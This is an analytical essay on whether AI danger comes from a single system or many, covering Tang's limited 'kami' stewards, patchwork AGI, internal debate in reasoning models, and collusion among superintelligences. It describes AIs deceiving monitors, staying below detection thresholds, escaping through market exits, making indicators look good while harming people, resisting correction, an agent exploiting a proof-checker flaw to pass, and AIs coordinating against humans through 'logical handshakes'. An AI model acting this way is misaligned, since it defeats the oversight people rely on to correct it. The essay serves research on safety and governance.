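Another commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* pointed out that organic alignment among humans has produced rulers like Stalin and Mao. One can see these rulers as cases of deceptive alignment, in which someone seems to share a group's goals until they are powerful enough to ignore those goals. The commenter also feared that organically aligned AIs would come to regard humans as parasites rather than useful parts of the whole. The commenter had found no discussion of either risk by Softmax and asked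 Shear about both.

The second risk is that a group of AIs that sincerely cared about the flourishing of the whole might decide that the whole would do better without people. Even a healthy body kills some of its own cells, such as those between an embryo's fingers, which die so that the fingers can separate. If the group had an immune system, it might then attack people as foreign. This could happen without a decisive system, and even if organic alignment succeeded.

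Softmax does not appear to have answered either objection directly. According to the reply about fixed specifications, an AI should care about the survival of the whole "and of its parts", which would protect people if the AI still counted them among the parts. Agarwal wants AI to stay in touch with people as their values change, as a couple must keep talking after their wedding. But neither explains how to train an AI that would keep doing these things once people became a burden to it.

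## Audrey Tang's community-scale AI

Softmax hopes that AI systems will come to care about a whole that includes people. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, would instead limit what each system can do and tie it to one community that can switch it off. In October 2025, Tang discussed this plan with an alignment researcher who writes as Plex and doubted that such limits would last. The transcript is on SayIt, a public archive of speeches and conversations.

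### Stewards with limits

Tang had set out the plan a month earlier in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* (2025), a talk at Google DeepMind. Each AI would be a "kami", after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or tree. A river's kami has no ambition to manage the forest, but an AI has no such natural restraint, so its makers would have to impose limits: a cap on its computing power, a date on which it shuts down, a pact not to expand, and a rule that only a new democratic decision can widen its task.

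Tang runs the project with Caroline Green at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. On a design page for the project, they give the example of a city that licenses an AI to help with flood relief for six weeks. When a housing problem crosses the city's borders, the AI passes it to a regional steward. In the sixth week it hands its records to the housing office's own AI and shuts down. Stewards at the same level cooperate under shared rules, and a problem moves up a level only when the level below cannot solve it.

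Tang's confidence in this approach comes partly from experience. In 2024 scammers flooded Taiwanese social media with fake videos of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offering investment advice. The government sent 200,000 text messages asking people what to do. Then 447 citizens deliberated online in groups of about ten, while AI systems transcribed and combined their proposals. Tang reports that over 85 per cent supported the final package. Within months, advertisers on social media had to prove who they were. Tang later offered this process as a model for alignment in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

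The law seems to have worked in Taiwan, where Tang says the fake advertisements disappeared. But Civic AI, the project's website, cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta had rerouted them to nearby countries without the same rules. Japan then began to prepare a similar law. A community can therefore protect itself quickly while leaving the source of the harm as strong as before. Other countries have time to copy a law against scammers, but they might not have time to copy a defense against an AI that was trying to take over.

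### Why limits might not last

Tang distinguishes between making one AI loyal and keeping a society of loyal AIs from fighting, and offers the kami mainly as an answer to the second problem. Plex thought the first would overwhelm it. In the comments on Tang's talk and in the conversation, Plex argued roughly as follows:

1. A capable agent looks ahead and steers towards the futures it prefers. These include futures in which it will be able to steer better.
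2. If people live alongside far-superhuman AIs, the AIs therefore gain influence and the people lose it.
3. AIs that spend less on people have more to spend on competing with each other, so they displace those that spend more.
4. Limits on an AI are a handicap in this competition, so they tend to wear away.
5. A group that abandons the limits beats the groups that keep them.

Plex illustrated the third step with a rule that every AI-run spaceship must carry 100,000 conscious humans. AIs competing for power would obey it using as few resources as they could.

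Small differences in growth add up. To take an example that is not from the conversation, suppose one AI reinvests everything it gains and doubles its resources each round. A second AI starts level but spends a twentieth of its gains on people, so it grows by 95 per cent a round. The first has about twice as much as the second after 27 rounds, and over 12 times as much after 100. People would have decades to respond if a round took a year, but months if it took a week.

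However, the second AI has still grown enormously, and the people it looks after may be doing well. They are in danger only if the first AI can take what the second has, or outbid it for something both need, such as land or electricity. Plex's third step therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and whether anyone enforces property rights, as well as growth.

For the fourth step, Plex described two sources of pressure. An AI with some control over its own development has reason to think more clearly and gain more influence, because both help with almost any goal. Customers add to the pressure because many would like to tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and leave it to work out how.

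One reader of Tang's talk doubted that Plex's argument was settled. Retraining a very large network whenever it learns something might take so much energy that many specialised AIs, each learning a little, would be more efficient than a single giant one. People could also offer AIs access to humanity's collective knowledge on condition that they follow certain rules. This gives AIs a reason to accept limits as long as people know things the AIs need and can't find out for themselves.

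### Mitochondria

Tang first replied that Plex had assumed people and AIs would remain separate. Tang was thinking of symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a new one. Mitochondria, for example, which supply most of the energy in our cells, descend from bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. In Tang's view, a mitochondrion still has agency in some sense, although the outer cell represents it. People might likewise become part of a larger agent. Tang had recently heard Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas present a theory of such mergers, in which the result looks like a singleton from outside but is multipolar inside.

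Tang conceded that an agent which maximises something will by default beat one that stops at "good enough", and that if the two merely coexist, a singleton eventually takes over. Tang hoped that a merger would be more stable.

Plex expected the merged agents to keep competing. Those that ignored the people inside them would decide faster and win, because human input would be "an unnecessary appendage". Mitochondria offer some support for this view. They have lasted because nearly all complex cells depend on them, but they have lost most of their genes, and human mitochondria keep only 37. One microbe from the gut of a chinchilla gets its energy in another way and has lost its mitochondria. Being inside a larger organism protects a part for as long as the organism needs it, so a merger, like Softmax's plan, leaves open whether an AI would still care about people it no longer needed.

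Tang returned to the idea in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates* (Shapira and Tang, 2026). Tang pointed out that crops shaped the lives of farmers, who move thousands of times faster than the plants do. Shapira replied that today's apples are already very different from their ancestors and that future ones might not need seeds at all. Shapira also compared humanity to people clinging to a plane as it takes off, and Tang suggested that "the apple could be inside the plane." When Shapira objected that AI companies contain people but the AIs they build do not, Tang described a takeoff in which the abilities of all humanity rise together. Tang wants that outcome but doesn't explain why later generations of AI would continue to include people.

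### The Culture

In the conversation with Plex, Tang also brought up Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation run by superintelligent Minds that enjoy having humans around. Plex thought the Culture was a reasonably successful utopia but counted it as a kind of singleton, because its Minds have in effect merged their values and would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive. Plex feared a world in which the Minds are out for themselves and nobody at the top punishes those that defect.

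Tang agreed that a community might govern itself well and still lose to an "ironclad", an outsider that had devoted its resources to industrial power while the community tended its gardens. By this point both wanted a stable system at the top that would prevent very bad things and leave plenty of freedom below it.

Such a system would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or close to one, like the coalition that Kulveit's ecosystem would need. Tang, however, presents the kami as the alternative to a singleton, and told Plex that communities should settle moral questions at gradually higher levels but "never at the very top level". The two positions are compatible if the top level only forbids a few things, such as building an AI without limits, and communities decide the rest. But even one prohibition works only if somebody can enforce it against the strongest party.

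The same difficulty arises with each steward. Tang and Green warn that a kami that acquires the means to exceed its caps is dangerous even if it never leaves its assigned task. They want independent infrastructure to verify the caps, so nobody has to rely on the AI's own reports. The infrastructure protects people only while the AI cannot deceive or disable it.

### Defence and detection

Tang's second reply was that communities could police everyone else. It draws on d/acc, an approach associated with the programmer Vitalik Buterin, which favours technologies that make defence easier and spread power more widely. Communities that are easy to defend would adopt limits first and stay technically advanced. Larger players would then enforce the same limits where attack is easier.

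Taiwan's defence against scams works a little like community-scale AI. An AI recognises familiar kinds of fake advertisement, asks the celebrity shown whether the advertisement is genuine, and has it removed if it isn't. People need to report only new kinds. When another reader argued that any group of AIs could gain a huge advantage by dropping its limits, Tang answered that this is true where attack is easier than defence, but that limited, cooperative AIs should be able to withstand such a group where defence is easier.

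However, in the debate with Shapira, Tang spoke of an "inevitable window of offense dominance", when attack would be easier than defence and people would have to contain many small disasters. An AI that became decisive during that window could end the process before defenders caught up.

Plex thought policing would be difficult in any case, because a group can loosen its limits a little at a time, and hiding this takes much less effort than detecting it. Tang compared this to a strategy game in which the early moves of a player who plans to defect look just like those of an honest one.

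Plex also worried that if Claude 7 builds Claude 8, it may accidentally leave out something that made Claude 7 friendly, and nobody has a theory that would prevent this at every step. Ordinary safety measures would only make such a failure unlikely. Tang wanted rules that would make it impossible, but did not claim to have them. In Tang's plan, people would first learn to control today's recommendation algorithms, then use them to coordinate better, and only then build kami. Plex liked every stage except building kami.

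AI systems have since begun to train other AI systems. In an interview for Japanese television (*2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang, 2026), Tang described how OpenAI's model Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna. Researchers gave brief instructions, and Sol chose the settings, allocated the chips, started the run and checked it. Tang considered this less worrying than an AI training a successor more capable than itself, the case Plex had in mind.

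### The ozone treaty

Tang's third reply was that limited AIs could be the better investment. Once everyone knew this, building an AI without limits would seem as irresponsible as making Freon, a refrigerant that destroys the ozone layer. Plex thought instead that a company earns more the fewer limits it places on its AI, until the AI is capable enough to kill everyone. Tang asked why, if that were so, people had stopped making Freon.

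Plex answered that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements and were under enough pressure to use them. Tang objected that nobody had perfect replacements ready. The Montreal Protocol set a deadline, which made companies invest in alternatives they knew about but had not developed.

The history supports parts of both accounts. Freon was DuPont's brand of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which came into use around 1930 because they were safer than the toxic or flammable refrigerants of the time. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up when it saw no market for them. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halving CFC use by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty, and in 1992 they agreed to end production in industrial countries by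 1996. Tang is right that the commitment came before the substitutes were ready for the market. But chemists already had promising candidates, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue.

Plex doubted that the example would scale, because nobody has held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Two other differences weaken the comparison. CFCs mix into the air, so when factories in eastern China began making one of them illegally in the 2010s, monitoring stations on other continents detected it. An AI that exceeds its limits inside a data centre gives off no such signal. The damage from CFCs also grows with the amount released, so the ozone layer could withstand some cheating, whereas a single decisive system would be enough to defeat a treaty on AI.

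Tang applied the example differently in the debate with Shapira, who wanted governments to prepare an off switch for AI. Tang thought this defensible but politically unlikely, as a proposal to stop all refrigeration would have been in the 1980s. Tang preferred to measure the danger more accurately and develop a substitute, namely AI whose inner workings people can inspect. Shapira pointed out that experts in the 1980s would have expected to have decades, whereas many AI experts speak of a few years. Tang answered that a shorter timeline does not change the order of the steps. A shorter timeline does, however, reduce the chance of finishing them.

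Civic AI proposes several ways to make limited AI profitable. For instance, governments could buy only systems that outsiders can audit, or make providers let people keep their contacts when they switch, as a Utah law does for social networks. These measures would help small providers that lose customers only because switching is hard. They would also let customers move to whichever AI does most for them, which Plex expects to be the one with the fewest limits. Civic AI's *inside the kami* draws on research suggesting that specialised systems can outperform general ones. If that proved true across most of the economy, it would be Tang's best answer to Plex.

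### Deciding to stop

Tang's last reply was that well-coordinated communities might discover that they couldn't safely build a more powerful AI, and so decide not to. Plex called this a win, though a very ambitious one. It is close to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but Tang would argue for it differently. Before September 2001, stronger cockpit doors would have been hard to defend as a policy, because they cost money and, if they had worked, nothing visible would have happened. Tang therefore wants measures that reduce political polarisation now and also make it possible to agree on a halt later.

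Plex has another reason for wanting better coordination. Even if no AI ever gets far ahead, Plex thinks people will lose because they will keep handing decisions to AI systems whenever that is convenient or profitable. No single step would have to look like a breach of anyone's limits, and the whole process might take only a few years. Tang proposed public dashboards to show when events were drifting away from what people want. Plex thought these would help for a while, but that a capable enough AI could make every indicator look good while people were worse off in ways nobody had thought to measure. If Plex is right, a balance of power among AIs would not be enough to protect people.

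Tang and Plex still disagree mainly about whether good local decisions add up to a good whole. Tang favours an idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which people gradually blend their wishes by dealing with one another, over Yudkowsky's proposal to have an AI extrapolate those wishes. Tang considers moral questions fairly easy within one community and expects neighbouring communities to settle what is left. Plex feared something like a cancer, where each step looks healthy up close but the result horrifies everyone. Plex still thought researchers need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability before they build powerful agents. But Plex ranked Tang's work among the most useful, because better coordination might help people find that theory or avoid needing it.

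### What Tang has published since

Much of Tang's later work concerns present-day institutions. *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (Tang, 2026), for example, argues that cities should use AI to connect residents with the workers who can solve their problems, not to replace those workers.

Tang has become more explicit about limiting more powerful AI. In the September 2026 interview, Tang said that translation and other uses known to be safe should keep accelerating, but that computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to those uses instead. Tang also said that society's ability to check AI was falling behind, and that AI might become impossible to stop as a result. This is close to asking for a halt to frontier AI development, though Tang doesn't call it one.

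Towards the end of the debate with Shapira, Tang said that if humanity knew of a safer kind of AI but failed to switch to it, "we're certainly doomed". Tang would not put a probability on this.

The project's claims are fairly modest. Tang and Green write in *6-Pack of Care* that it does not solve the problem of controlling a frontier model from the inside. Civic AI offers only "partial protection" against a superintelligence built without limits. It argues that thousands of locally owned AIs would be harder to defeat than one central system, much as a varied ecosystem survives a disease that would wipe out a field planted with one crop.

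How much this helps depends on how different the local AIs are. One tool Tang recommends, which OpenAI developed with the safety organisation ROOST, lets each community write its own rules for a shared open model. Many communities could then have different rules but the same underlying network, so an attacker who found a flaw in that network could use it against all of them. Communities that trained separate models would avoid this weakness, but few could afford to train one capable enough to defend them.

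## Google researchers on intelligence arising from many agents

Tang wants to keep AI dispersed by limiting what each system may do. Some researchers at Google think it may start out dispersed without anyone arranging this, because the first AI that can do everything a person can may be a network of many systems. People who expect a single superintelligence would then be wrong about how such intelligence arises, but the danger they describe might still be real.

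### The patchwork hypothesis

AI models have uneven abilities. The same model may solve a problem that would challenge a doctoral student and then get an easy one wrong. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a group of such models could still reach AGI together, each making up for what the others lack. They call this a patchwork AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent could write. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the revenue figures, and another to run code that looks for trends, then combines their results. A larger group might be organised like a firm, with a coordinator, or like a market, in which agents buy each other's skills and nobody is in charge. The group could also include people. If the agents set the goals and used people only for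 narrow jobs, such as physical work, the researchers would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

The main reason to expect a patchwork is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers can profit by supplying many specialised agents. Progress then comes largely from better ways of sending each task to the right agent. Useful knowledge is also scattered among many people and firms, which economists commonly give as a reason to prefer markets to central planning.

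How soon this happens depends on how cheaply companies can connect agents. Common communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, reduce the cost. But companies usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, as they did with electricity. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could emerge slowly, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinating program into an existing network.

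Drexler proposed an earlier version of this idea in his model of AI services, which the Prague group also drew on. In 2019 he argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from one agent. A translation service, for instance, translates a document and stops. In this model, services also develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. But Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may become a superagent, as a corporation does, so giving each member a bounded task would not guarantee that the group's aims were bounded.

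### Signs and safeguards

Developers could recognise a single AGI by testing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival, and people might fail to notice it. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. Since this ability may grow gradually, they would also track the difficulty of the tasks the best coalitions can manage and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. Another warning sign would be an "intelligence core", their term for a set of agents that settle into lasting, heavy communication with each other.

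They propose four layers of defence, and are open about the difficulties of each.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A closed trading environment with monitored exits; automatic halts | Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every exit is a possible escape route |
| Safety of each agent | Tests before entry; a reliable way to interrupt it | Nobody may be able to contain an individual agent completely |
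| Monitoring | Tracking of transactions; trained human overseers | Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold |
| Regulation | Legal liability; insurance; limits on monopolies | Whoever captures the central enforcement system could disable it or use it as a weapon |

In one example of market design, many agents share a database. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise the pressure that Plex described to Tang, which is that careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and money. They hope safety certificates would let careful agents charge more.

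No layer has to be perfect if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the failures are independent, all four layers miss only one event in 10,000. If the same cause is behind every miss, all four miss one in ten. An AI far more capable than its overseers could be such a cause, since it might deceive the monitors, find gaps in the market rules and manipulate the regulators. The four layers therefore protect much better against ordinary accidents and moderately capable agents than against the kind of system Yudkowsky worries about.

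### A social intelligence explosion

Tomašev and colleagues say only that AGI may first emerge as a patchwork. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go much further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the idea of one mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

Evans and colleagues base their argument on history. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of the social group. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not understand how the accounts served the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe. Large language models learn from the written record of all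 this. The researchers expect the next large increase in intelligence to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, with intelligence growing "like a city" as the agents copy themselves, share out tasks and recombine the results.

They give too little weight to brains in this history. The primate research they cite links larger groups to larger brains, so it doesn't separate the effect of society from that of better brains. People also couldn't redesign their brains, so better organisation was their only quick route to greater intelligence. AI developers can improve both the AIs' design and their organisation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that because AI systems can change their own design quickly, such changes may matter much more for them than genetic evolution has for humans since our species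 appeared. The past is a good reason to expect groups of AIs to be powerful, but a weak reason to rule out a single AI that is far better than the rest.

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, reach a similar conclusion from research on scientific discovery. For decades most doctors thought stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a varied team of AIs would likewise explore more ideas than a single superintelligent agent and settle less quickly on a wrong one. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group outperforms a group of the best individuals on a hard problem. The theorem assumes that no individual can always find the best answer. That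 may be true even of a superintelligence, but the theorem doesn't show how a diverse group of much weaker agents would compare with one.

Running many agents also does not guarantee that they will think differently. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which populations of AI agents developed shared biases without central control, and other work that links dense communication to premature agreement on scientific ideas. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the members are usually one general model with different instructions. These groups benefit mainly from working in parallel. Even that benefit may disappear when a single agent has the same number of tokens to think with. Under that condition, research cited in *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found that single agents outperformed multi-agent systems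 on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

### Debates inside one model

Evans and colleagues also argue that a single reasoning model is already a kind of society. They rely on experiments in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) by Kim, Lai and colleagues, who include Evans and Agüera y Arcas. Kim and colleagues looked for signs of conversation in the thoughts that reasoning models write out before they answer.

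Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They used another AI model to count how often the resulting text contained questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, disagreements or reconciliations of opposing views. They then compared each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart on the same problems, adjusting for the length of the text. DeepSeek-R1's text was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

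The AI judge also sorted the text into distinct voices. To check that it could do this, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82 per cent of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. The judge can therefore tell real speakers apart fairly well, but this doesn't prove that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers.

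To test whether the conversation helped, they intervened in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the pattern the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

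The second result is less impressive than the first. Weakening the pattern made all four conversational behaviours rarer but lowered the model's score by only 3.3 percentage points, so its normal performance does not seem to have depended much on them. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work far more often, and the checking could explain the gain. Checking doesn't require a debate between voices, since a person working alone may also say "Oh, that's wrong" and start again.

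Kim and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on these puzzles, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning showed more self-questioning and disagreement, though the training did not directly reward either. In another experiment, they first trained some models on examples of reasoning written as dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, accuracy was 38 per cent with dialogues and 28 per cent with monologues. The original model, trained on neither, eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. In a second family of models, the gap between dialogues and monologues widened, with accuracy at 40 and about 18 per cent respectively after 150 steps.

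These results make it plausible that something like internal debate helps a model to reason. Evans and colleagues go further and write that it "causally accounts" for the advantage of large reasoning models, but the evidence for this is weaker. The interventions used models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on one kind of puzzle. For the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues report only statistical associations. They decline to say whether the text comes from a simulated group or from one mind that imagines a group.

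The objection to multi-scale framings doesn't depend on the answer, since it needs only one centre of power. The voices in these experiments appeared because they helped a model answer correctly, and they had no separate power to stop it from acting on its conclusions. If internal debate makes a model more capable, it could help one system get ahead of others.

### Single models in late 2026

The patchwork hypothesis assumes that individual agents have large gaps in their abilities. As evidence, Tomašev and colleagues cite METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes about half the time. They note that most models' horizons on software tasks are under three hours.

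The best models soon exceeded that figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain (the range is 5 to 66 hours) because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 13 times the three hours that Tomašev and colleagues mention.

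A software project that once seemed to need a team of agents may therefore need only one. But single models still do some tasks poorly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

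Gaps of this kind give little support to the patchwork hypothesis, because agents can make up for each other's weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ. Faisal reports that no model reached the human standard on the tasks that required judgement. If every model lacks the same ability, a network of them will probably lack it too, unless people supply it.

The argument from cost is stronger, since even a model with no gaps might be too expensive for routine work. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper. A slight saving might not justify the trouble of coordinating them.

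More importantly, the cost argument is about what most customers will buy. A government or company that wanted to dominate its rivals might pay almost any price for the strongest system. Cheap specialised agents could do nearly all the world's work while one organisation owned an AI that could overpower them.

### How intelligence arises and who controls it

Well over 100,000 people contributed to the Manhattan Project. Most of them didn't know what they were building, and nobody could have built the atom bomb alone, yet a single government controlled the result. Similarly, the intelligence behind the Sumerian accounts was spread across a system of scribes and records, but that system helped temples and palaces control the grain.

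A patchwork AGI could likewise have a single owner. Whoever ran the coordinating program could decide which agents got work, what they learned about the task and who received the result. The agents might also be copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage, because copies are less likely to work against each other. A critic would see it as the danger, since agents that never oppose each other could act as a bloc. An intelligence core might become such a bloc even if it began as a loose network of independent agents. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a group of agents could outcompete the rest of the market and then use its resources to resist correction.

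Genewein and colleagues allow that superintelligence could be either a single mind or a society of agents. They describe four routes to it from AGI: larger models, new methods, groups of agents and recursive self-improvement. Progress on one route may speed up the others. They define superintelligence roughly as the ability to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years. Under this definition, millions of copies of one model could together be a single superintelligence.

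They also explain why groups of AIs might be more centralised than groups of people. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large organisations need layers of managers, and much of what people at the bottom know never reaches the top. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to everyone at once. That possibility weakens one of the economic arguments for a patchwork, because markets have less of an advantage over central planning if the planner can collect the scattered knowledge.

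Collective intelligence could help concentrate power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. If larger groups of AIs are more intelligent, the owner of the most chips has an advantage that smaller owners can't match by organising their own agents better.

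Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the rest of the world would push back against a single superintelligence. They imagine AI booking systems that reserve more restaurant tables than they need, to secure one for each customer. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are fully booked end up with empty tables. In general, the more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour, which makes the AI's strategy less effective.

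That is a good reason to expect trouble for an AI that ignores how others will react, but it is less reassuring about an AI that predicts their reactions or leaves them unable to react. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company can change its systems in days, while laws and customs take months or years to adapt.

### Institutions in which power checks power

Evans and colleagues' best answer is to build institutions for AI. They compare the usual way of training a model, in which people correct its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A court, for example, works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI systems, and argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial,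 should regulate itself. A labour department's AI might audit the software a company uses to choose staff, and a court's AI might check the risk assessments made by the executive branch's AI.

They trace this idea to the founders of the United States. The essay they cite from *The Federalist*, the 1788 case for the American constitution, says that such a system must give the members of each branch both the means and a motive to resist the other branches.

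An AI auditor's means would include access to the system it audits, enough ability to understand what it finds, and the support of someone who can enforce its decision. A court can rule against a company because the state is stronger than the company, but no state would be stronger than a decisive system. The auditor's motive is also hard to secure. If the company and the labour department both use the same developer's model, the auditor may share the faults of the system it examines, and the developer may control both.

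Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which some AI agents tried to stop others from cheating but lacked the means. The agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference, where they had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a fault in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Several other agents, without being told to, criticised the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment thought that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that any institution set up to do this would also need protection against collusion and persuasion among its members.

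Institutions would therefore need real authority before any single system became strong enough to ignore them. Monitoring for intelligence cores could help at that stage. If regulators saw a core forming early, they could cut off its resources, and other agents could refuse to deal with it. But monitoring works only for agents that trade in a market regulators can observe. A company that trained a far more capable model in its own data centre and used it only for its own research might produce no transactions for regulators to see.

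## Whether many superintelligences would act as one

Any plan in which AI systems keep one another in check assumes that they will not join forces. Even if no single AI can beat the rest, several might agree to act together and exclude humans. Such a bloc would be one centre of power, so the objection to multi-scale framings would apply to it too. A slow takeoff or a close race between developers would not prevent such a bloc from forming.

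### Drexler's argument and Yudkowsky's answer

Eric Drexler, who had proposed the model of AI services, argued in 2022 that people could use superintelligent systems without letting them collude. People decide how many systems to run, what each one knows, what task it has and which others it can contact. One system might propose a plan while others, trained differently, look for faults in it. The systems could deceive people only if all of them took part, which gets harder as their number and variety grow. Drexler thought other researchers had dismissed such approaches on a vague expectation that clever entities would conspire, and he wanted something more like a theorem before anyone ruled out a promising one.

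One reader argued that if people shut down every model they catch deceiving them, one of twenty conspirators could get the other nineteen shut down by telling the truth. Each therefore has a reason to confess before another does.

Yudkowsky answered that if twenty entities far smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it takes "a certain hubris" to think that people can make them betray each other. They might find a strategy nobody had foreseen, or each might cooperate with any other that seemed likely enough to do the same. He offered no proof, and he accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor, but he doubted that anyone could find such a set with present training methods before it was too late.

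AIs with quite different goals could still have reason to cooperate against people. Another reader doubted this, arguing that if two AIs want to rebuild the galaxy in different ways, only one can succeed, so any alliance between them is temporary, and one of them might just as well ally with humanity. But suppose each AI values getting everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0. If people are going to switch both AIs off, each expects 0. If the two get rid of people and then toss a coin for the universe, each expects ½. They should therefore cooperate, and it doesn't help people if the winner later destroys the loser. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would see no benefit, because each would find the other's victory as bad as its own was good.

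However, people could offer an AI something better than being switched off. Suppose each of twenty AIs is guaranteed 1 per cent of all resources if it stays loyal, or it can join a plot that has an even chance of success and would give each member 5 per cent if it succeeded. The plot is worth 2.5 per cent on average, so an AI that always wants more would join. An AI that needs little to be satisfied would take the 1 per cent if it trusted people to keep their word.

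Yudkowsky allowed that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them to stop somebody from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using them for limited tasks in engineering, planning and security testing, to build strong defences before the stronger systems arrived. Whatever those systems then planned would have little effect. Yudkowsky thought it would be safer to build one AI that thought only about a single engineering problem, because AIs that spy on each other have to be good at thinking about other minds and about deception. He would rather an AI didn't learn those skills.

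### Logical handshakes

A conspirator's main difficulty is knowing whom to trust. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to solve this with "logical handshakes", in which agents verify each other's reasoning and so can rely on each other's commitments. In the simplest case, it would work like this:

1. Two AIs would both gain by cooperating, but each would lose badly if it cooperated and the other didn't.
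2. The first examines the second's program and proves that it will cooperate with any agent that provably cooperates in return.
3. The second proves the same about the first.
4. Both cooperate. An AI that intended to cheat would have failed the examination, so neither could have gained by planning to.

The AIs might also build a new AI together, give it a weighted combination of their goals, and hand over everything they own to it. Some researchers think superintelligences could cooperate without any contact. They argue that if there is one best way to reason, all superintelligences will come to reason in nearly the same way, and each will be able to predict the others' decisions by examining its own.

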